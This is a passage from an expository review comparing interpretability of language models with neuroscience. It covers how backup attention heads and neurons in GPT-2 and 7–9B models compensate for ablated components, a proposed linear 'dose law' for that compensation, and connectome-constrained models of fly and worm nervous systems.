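|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact network | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative of the output in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablation with the primary set removed | 1 | 0 |

Any score calculated from the first three rows must therefore be the same for a perfect backup and an irrelevant component.

This result doesn't limit someone who can read the weights and run any intervention. In the example, the formula shows that b has a path to the output and n has none. Slightly weakening the primary set also distinguishes them. When q is 0.9, the derivative with respect to b is 0.1, while the derivative with respect to n is still 0. Reading the weights is less informative in a large network, because nearly every component has some path to the output. The remaining difficulty is finding which components to weaken and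 on which prompts.

The proof also covers only measurements of each candidate alone. Measurements that relate a candidate to the name movers, or to particular words, can work well in the intact network. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, and got an AUROC of 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing what a name mover does.

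The researchers then predicted backups without removing anything. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and whose weights copy a name to the output. Among these, the three with the largest direct contributions were the three known name movers. The researchers took five heads with small contributions as the predicted backups. Three of these were already known backups, and later tests suggested that the other two, heads 1 and 6 in layer 11, also compensate. After the researchers removed the name movers, holding the five predicted backups at their original outputs reduced the margin by 0.51 logits, compared with 0.13 for similar heads. So researchers can identify at least some backups in advance if they already understand the job those heads back up.

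Another method is activation patching, which can be done in two directions. A researcher can run the model on the original prompt and insert one component's activation from an altered prompt, or run it on the altered prompt and insert the activation from the original. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directions. Their effects differ by an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the network.

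Suppose both inputs to the OR gate are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Changing one input to 0 on the original prompt leaves the output at 1, so the effect is 0. Restoring one input to 1 on the altered prompt raises the output from 0 to 1, so the effect is 1. The interaction is 0 − 1 = −1, which completely hides the input's importance in the first test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that negative interactions hide GPT-2's backup heads in the same way.

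The interaction is zero if the output is the sum of one part that depends on the component and another that depends on the rest. Otherwise, it tends to grow with the difference between the two prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the two directions of patching ranked heads similarly when the altered prompt only swapped the names, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was only 0.15. Using the reverse direction alone misses components that work only together with others. On this task, it gave almost no importance to the heads that detect a repeated name.

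### The dose law

Ahmad and colleagues think ablation changes only the signal that the compensating components receive, not how they respond to it, although the word "backup" suggests a component that starts working when another fails.

Researchers asked four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two feed-forward neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those for the partner statement reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 53 to 57 per cent.

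To compare different interventions on the core, they put them on one scale, the dose λ:

```
λ = 2(m − v) / Δ
```

Here v is the value to which the researcher sets a core neuron, m is the average of the neuron's normal activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of 1, setting it to 4 gives 0, and setting it to 2 gives −1. Zero ablation gives −2, which reverses the signal and pushes the neuron well past its normal value for a false statement. For the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the signal that the statement is false.

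Mean ablation is also uneven. Ahmad and colleagues calculated its dose for two of GPT-2 Small's name movers. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs for one name mover and 8 per cent for the other.

They then measured how the contribution of later components changes with the dose. A component's contribution, E, is the drop in the right answer's lead when its activation is replaced with its value on the partner statement. Both values come from runs in which the core has the same dose. Between doses of −1 and 1, they propose that:

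```
E = own + γ × λ
```

The constant, own, is what the component contributes from sources other than the core. The slope, γ, is its coupling to the core. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

For example, suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.3. The component contributes 0.2 in the intact network, 0.5 when the core is neutral and 0.8 when the core's signal is reversed. Someone who saw only the first two numbers might conclude that a backup had been activated, even though the coupling never changed. The example also shows that a counterweight can support the right answer overall, even though the part of its contribution that comes from the core opposes that answer.

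One neuron in Qwen2.5 7B opposes the right answer much more strongly. Its contribution on true statements was −2.86 in the intact model and −0.50 with the core's signal reversed. Because its opposition weakened, the lead fell less than it otherwise would have.

Ahmad and colleagues chose later components whose write-out weights promote or suppress words about truth or falsity. The core could reach 81 of them, most of which were single neurons. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and these 68 consisted of 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The proportion of counterweights may differ among components chosen another way.

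Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. This is decent evidence that the response is smooth, but it doesn't show that the response is linear. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the new values better, and so did a quadratic curve, as they acknowledge. Beyond a dose of −1, most of the responses levelled off and the law no longer held.

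The law also fitted part of the "John and Mary" circuit. With two name movers as the core, seven of the ten later heads tested followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppressing head in layer 10 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as large as the next largest. The third name mover was also a counterweight, so even a head that normally does the same work as the other name movers can partly compensate for them.

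Of the three exceptions, two had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The third, another suppressing head, had a curved response because it received much of the core's signal through the copy-suppressing head. When the researchers added that head to the core, the curve became nearly straight. (With another choice of reference runs, all ten heads had slopes reliably different from zero, but the lines predicted new doses less well.)

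### Predicting the coupling from the weights

If everything after the core were linear, the law would follow from arithmetic. Suppose a later component's activation rises by g for each unit of the core's activation, and each unit of that later activation adds w to the right answer's lead. At dose λ, the core's activation on the current statement is m − λΔ/2, and on the partner it is m + λΔ/2. The difference is −λΔ, so the part of the contribution that comes from the core is −wgΔλ. The slope is therefore:

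```
γ = −w × g × Δ
```

On the direct path, g depends on the dot product of the core's write-out vector and the later component's read-in weights. So before ablating anything, a researcher should be able to estimate from the weights which components are strongly coupled to the core.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by calculating the cosine between the core's write-out vector and each later component's read-in weights. They ignored its sign and compared it with the cosines for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of the slope ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

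These correlations are fairly strong for a calculation that uses no prompts, but the alignment predicts only the order of the slopes, not their values. It also gives no sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. In the formula above, the sign depends on w and Δ as well as g, and in a gated unit g can change sign with the activations. The calculation covers only the direct path, so it misses components that the core reaches through intermediate components or by changing where a head attends.

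Ahmad and colleagues also found that alignment correlated with a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as with the slope, with rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.86. The correlation with contribution is hard to avoid, because at a dose of 1 the contribution equals own + γ. High alignment may therefore identify components that matter to the verdict in general, rather than specifically those that will compensate.

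For GPT-2's attention heads, they compared the core's write-out weights with the query, key and value weights separately. Among the ten later heads, alignment with the query weights had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of the slope, compared with about −0.25 for both the key and value weights. This fits the earlier evidence that backup heads respond to the name movers by changing where they attend, though ten heads in one model are a small sample.

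### Is a backup recruited or already coupled?

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In Gong and colleagues' example, b contributes 1 − q, which falls linearly as q rises, so the perfect dormant backup follows a law of the same form as the dose law. Its effect is zero in the intact network, but its coupling to the primary set is nonzero. Ahmad and colleagues' account would fail only for a component whose coupling is close to zero until the ablation, and they accept that their experiments don't rule out such a component.

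The backups in GPT-2 are also partly active in the intact network. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps. Ablating one backup reduced the margin by an average of 0.047 in the intact network, and by 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 after the successive steps. These increases are nearly equal, as they would be with a fixed coupling.

The two methods still identify somewhat different components. Gong and colleagues' score depends on the size of an effect and ignores its sign. If a suppressing head lowers the margin by 2 in the intact network and by 1 after the ablation, its effect has shrunk, so it gets a negative score. But the change adds 1 to the margin, so the same head is a counterweight in the dose law. Conversely, Gong and colleagues present head 6 in layer 10 as a clear example of a backup, because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name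 movers are removed. In their main analysis, Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish this head's slope from zero. The interventions differed, since one study zeroed three name movers and the other swapped the signals of two.

Gupta and colleagues measured both kinds of compensation in the same models. They ablated heads that together contributed about 0.8 logits to the right name, then held selected backups, and later two suppressing heads as well, at their outputs from the intact run:

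| Fall in margin, in logits | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| All other components free to respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Backups held | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Backups and suppressing heads held | 0.73 | 1.02 |

Most of the compensation in the smaller model came from the suppressing heads, while in the larger one the backups contributed more. Holding a component fixed shows that its response mattered, but not whether the response came from a fixed coupling.

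In another test, Gupta and colleagues removed the ablated heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still contributed more than before, but the backups' contributions hardly changed. The backups therefore don't seem to respond to the ablated heads directly. They could still have a fixed coupling to those heads through other components, but comparing two sets of weights would miss it.

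Studies also disagree about how much normalization contributes to compensation. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5 per cent, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, after checking three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In the most extreme case, the Qwen neuron, normalization multiplied every component's direct effect by 0.89. This alone would have reduced the neuron's opposition from 2.86 to 2.55, a change of 0.31. Its contribution rose by 6.94, from negative to positive, and multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign.

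The two results are compatible because the experiments changed the residual stream in different ways. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with the opposite one. This doesn't generally reduce the stream's norm, as deleting a head often does, and they say their check doesn't apply to deletion. Gong and colleagues found that when GPT-2's name movers were deleted, the backups kept about 81 per cent of their growth in ablation effect with normalization held fixed. Normalization therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the measured growth in that case.

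An experiment to separate recruitment from a fixed coupling would have to change the primary set by small amounts in both directions. The gradual backup below follows Gong and colleagues' example. The other responds only when the primary set falls below half strength, and contributes 2 × relu(0.5 − q):

| Strength of the primary set, q | Gradual backup | Threshold backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
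| 1 (intact) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 (removed) | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary ablation compares only q = 1 with q = 0, where the two backups behave identically. Intermediate strengths distinguish them on a single prompt, but averages over many prompts may not. Suppose a backup switches on abruptly, at a different strength on each prompt, and these strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its average contribution is then 1 − q, the same as the gradual backup's. The published evidence for smooth responses consists of such averages, so it doesn't rule out abrupt switching on individual prompts.

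Strengthening the primary set above its normal level avoids this problem. A component with a fixed negative coupling should then contribute less than in the intact network, while a backup that responds only to a loss should not change. The researcher would hold the normalization factors fixed, keep the changes small enough to stay near normal activations, and record the response on each prompt separately. Ahmad and colleagues did not run this test, because they used only doses from the normal value downward.

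## Brains whose wiring has been mapped

A map of an animal brain's wiring gives much less information about the brain than a weight file gives about an artificial network. To make such a map, called a connectome, neuroscientists usually cut the brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and trace the neurons and synapses from slice to slice. It shows which neurons connect and how many synapses join each pair. *Connectomes*, a review of the field (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), points out that synapse counts don't translate directly into functional weights, and that the map leaves out much else that determines what a circuit does.

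| | Artificial network | Connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Which units connect | Exact | Nearly complete |
| Strength of a connection | Exact | Number of synapses, a rough guide |
| Whether it excites or inhibits | Exact | Inferred from other data, if at all |
| How a unit responds to its input | A known function | Unknown |
| Electrical connections between cells | None | Often missing |
| Chemical modulation | None | Unknown |
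| Changes through learning | None while the weights are fixed | A single moment |

These gaps affect even the simplest calculation of use, because synapse counts alone don't determine whether a variable raises or lowers a neuron's input. Suppose a neuron receives ten synapses from cell A and five from cell B, all excitatory, and a variable raises A's activity by 1 and lowers B's by 1. If every synapse is equally strong, the neuron's input rises by 10 − 5 = 5. If B's synapses are twice as strong as A's, the input doesn't change, and if they are three times as strong, it falls by 5.

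Knowing only which neurons connect can leave even more uncertainty about what a network computes. In *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks*, Talpir and Schneidman (2026) trained each of the 4,096 ways of wiring four neurons on all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four inputs. Most wirings could learn only a few of the functions perfectly, so knowing the wiring would rule out most of what the network might compute. But some could learn nearly all of them, and for those the wiring alone would rule out almost none.

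### One wiring diagram, several functions

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had most of its connectome since the 1980s. In *From the connectome to brain function*, Bargmann and Marder (2013) used the worm's nervous system and other small circuits to argue that, besides the wiring, researchers need to know how neurons behave over time and which chemicals are acting on them.

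Touch-sensitive neurons in the worm's tail form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. By killing cells with a laser, researchers found that only one of those classes was essential for moving away from a touch, and just two chemical synapses and two electrical connections lead to it. For touches to the head, two of 58 synapses form the essential link. The number of synapses is therefore a poor guide to which connections matter, much as the size of a weight was in the tiny language model. Another sensory neuron's chemical synapses make the worm avoid a pheromone, while its electrical connections promote the opposite behaviour, gathering with other worms.

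In the crab, about 27 neurons produce two rhythms that move the stomach, and many of the neurons can take part in either. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond for seconds to hours, determine which connections have an effect at a given time. They can silence a synapse that is visible under the microscope, or switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts. Because they can spread through the tissue, the microscope doesn't show which cells they act on.

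*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (Fyon, Franci and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a circuit with fixed wiring could switch a four-legged animal from a gallop to a trot. Four motor neurons each drive one leg. Two other neurons inhibit them in the pattern of a gallop, and another two in the pattern of a trot. Neuromodulation makes one pair fire in bursts and the other fire steadily, and the legs follow the rhythm of the bursting pair.

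The switch worked in all 200 simulated networks, although their neurons' conductances (how easily currents flow through the cell membrane) varied up to fivefold. The networks had identical connections and synaptic strengths, so even a connectome that included the strengths would not show which gait the animal was using. The wiring still limits which gaits are possible. Fyon and colleagues proved that the required gallop can't exist with one neuron per rhythm instead of two, and in 20 simulations with one, the legs never settled into a regular pattern. This is an engineered model whose controller adjusts each neuron separately according to that neuron's current state, so it shows what neuromodulation could do with fixed wiring but doesn't establish how any real animal changes gait.

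In an artificial network, the signals that open or block a path are activations, so researchers can record them and trace them back through known weights.

### Predicting the activity of a fly's neurons

One way to fill in the missing quantities is to assume that the circuit is good at a particular task. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They calculated each connection's weight as:

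```
weight = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse
```

The number of synapses came from the connectome, and their sign from separate data on neurotransmitters and receptors. The strength per synapse was unknown, but the researchers assumed it was the same for all connections between the same two cell types. Ten synapses between two given types were therefore twice as strong as five, but the model had to learn how the strength per synapse differed between pairs of types. Each cell type also had an unknown resting voltage and an unknown time constant, which determines how quickly it responds. This left 734 free parameters, compared with well over a million if the wiring had been unknown.

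Lappalainen and colleagues then trained the model to estimate the motion in film clips. A second network computed the estimate using only the simulated activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, so the modelled neurons had to make that comparison themselves. The researchers trained 50 versions with the same wiring and compared the ten best at the task with measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training.

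Researchers had established whether each of 32 cell types in the fly responds more strongly when light increases or when it decreases. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the main cells that provide their input don't respond selectively to direction. However, the models got the response of one of these input cells, Tm4, to brief flashes wrong.

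Both the wiring and training on the task contributed to the model's accuracy. The model still predicted preferences for light or dark well when it had the full connectome but random values for the free parameters, though it predicted direction selectivity poorly. It predicted neural activity poorly when it was trained but had only a list of which cell types connect.

Even together, the wiring and the task didn't determine a single answer. For T4c, the type of T4 cell that responds to upward motion in real flies, the 50 models fell into three groups:

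| Response of T4c in the model | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in the fly | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups performed the task almost equally well, but in the second, two of the cell types that inhibit T4c had swapped their preferences for light and dark. Networks with identical wiring and similar performance can therefore work by different mechanisms.

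Lappalainen and colleagues tested when their approach should work by building artificial networks whose parameters they knew. They trained these networks to classify handwritten digits, then tried to recover the neurons' activity from the wiring and the task. When 10 per cent of possible connections existed, the median correlation between true and recovered activity was 0.85. At 80 per cent it was 0.38, because a network with more unknown connection strengths can do the task in more ways. When they added estimates of the strengths, even noisy ones, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density.

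The fly results are strong evidence about what each neuron encodes, but weaker evidence about how the rest of the fly's brain uses that activity, because the motion estimate came from a network the researchers added, not one found in the fly. The model also omits electrical connections and neuromodulation.

### Recording a few neurons

A small example shows why some recordings can remove much of this ambiguity. An input x passes through two neurons in a row, and the task is to output x. Both connections have a known weight of 1, but each neuron multiplies its input by an unknown gain. Gains of 2 and ½ solve the task, as do ½ and 2. When x is 1, the first neuron's activity is 2 in one case and ½ in the other. Recording that neuron once determines its gain, and the task then determines the gain of the other.

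In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a theory of this situation for larger networks with feedback. They simulated a "teacher" network in place of a brain and gave a "student" network the same connections but not the individual neurons' properties. They then adjusted the student until it matched the recorded activity of some of the teacher's neurons, and checked whether it also matched the rest.

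With a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly how many independent patterns it combines, and not on the size of the network. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found this in several networks, including two based on fly connectomes, one for movement in larvae and one for the sense of direction in adults. Without the teacher's connections, the student failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. The theory can also be used to identify which neurons would be most informative to record next.

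Similarly, keeping only the fly vision models in which T4c preferred upward motion was enough to select the right preferences for the two inhibitory cell types as well. Real brains will probably be harder, because the student's neurons were of the same general kind as the teacher's, whereas no model includes everything that affects a living neuron.

### Does the fly's exact wiring matter?

Several groups have asked whether models with a fly's real wiring do better than models with shuffled wiring. A common control is degree-preserving rewiring, which swaps the ends of connections so that each neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs but has different partners.

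In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) used the fly vision model to show how an unfair comparison can favour the real wiring. When both networks started from parameters already trained on the real wiring, the real wiring had an error of 0.514 after five training steps, and a random network had an error of 0.698. The random network's error was 0.002 lower than the real wiring's when both started from the same random parameters. The real wiring still produced slightly less neural activity, which would save energy, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison network was rewired to preserve each neuron's number of connections.

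Dhiman's study makes a good case against the original comparison, but it can't show that the wiring is unimportant. Training stopped after at most ten steps, when the networks had probably learned very little. Each rewired network was made with 250,000 swaps, which can change at most 500,000 of the 1.5 million connections, so at least two thirds of the real wiring remained.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, examined how the values chosen for unmeasured properties, such as excitability, affect tests that compare real wiring with shuffled wiring. Researchers can choose values that make the real wiring work and use the same values for the shuffled wiring, which tends to favour the real wiring. They can also tune the values separately for each wiring, either freely or only within the range that independent measurements allow.

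Liu compared the three procedures in a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate smells with reward or punishment. The real wiring keeps dopamine signals for reward largely separate from those for punishment. This separation improved the model's memory by 22, 40 and 22 percentage points under the three procedures respectively. The real wiring from the cells that represent smells to the output neurons did 9 points better than a shuffled version under the first two procedures and 9 points worse under the third. This result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. Brain imaging suggests about 44 per cent, and at that value the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be wrong, and the comparison provides little evidence about the fly's wiring.

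Other results are mixed too:

- *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports a clear advantage for the real wiring. A controller based on the whole brain steered a simulated fly through sharp turns with an angle error of 8.29, compared with 13.55 after degree-preserving rewiring.
- *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) found that the real wiring slightly outperformed shuffled versions with the same total length of wiring and the same mix of short and long connections. Networks free of one or both of these constraints did better than the real wiring.
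- *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an earlier test of the circuit that keeps track of which way a fly is facing. The real wiring held a direction more accurately than 24 of 30 degree-preserving rewirings, which is not enough to rule out chance (p = 0.23).

Liu found that, under every procedure, the layout of the same compass circuit was essential for keeping a stable bump of activity, which marks the fly's direction. The two results may be compatible, because pilot work suggests that heavily shuffled networks can learn to hold a direction in a different way, at least for a short time. Results also depend on what the shuffling preserves. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) reports that its result changed depending on how the shuffling treated the boundary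 between sensory and motor neurons.

None of these tests directly measures use. A shuffled network may do as well as the real one after retraining, even if the fly depends on every connection.

Experiments that start from a specific prediction are more informative. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two subtypes of a fly neuron. Each subtype takes input from one kind of visual cell and inhibits the other kind. The wiring suggested a switch between two streams of information about fly-sized objects, and connections with neurons involved in aggression suggested that the fly's internal state could control the switch. Researchers then triggered aggression by activating neurons with light and found that the behaviour depended on the switch.

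### What complete data would and would not solve

Some of the difficulty in brains comes from missing data. Better measurements of synaptic strengths, cell properties and neuromodulators would reduce it, although small errors could still matter. In *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, Yu and Huang (2025) simulated networks of 200 neurons and estimated the weights from their activity. The estimated weights predicted future activity well when the activity was steady or repeated regularly. When it was chaotic, the predictions soon failed, even though the estimated weights were almost exactly right. Predicting the general character of the activity was easier than predicting its exact course.

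Artificial networks don't have this problem, because anyone can copy the weights exactly and run the network again on the same input. They also have no hidden parameters, so they can't differ as the three groups of fly models did, which had the same known connections but neurons that behaved differently. The weights, architecture and input determine the activations, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness.

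Even with complete data, neuroscientists would still face the difficulties that brains share with artificial networks. If they knew every weight, cell property and neuromodulator level in a monkey's brain, they could in principle simulate silencing the parietal area LIP and watch the animal's bias fade. They would still have to work out which other areas had compensated, as researchers did with GPT-2's backup heads, and whether the same areas would compensate in a different task.
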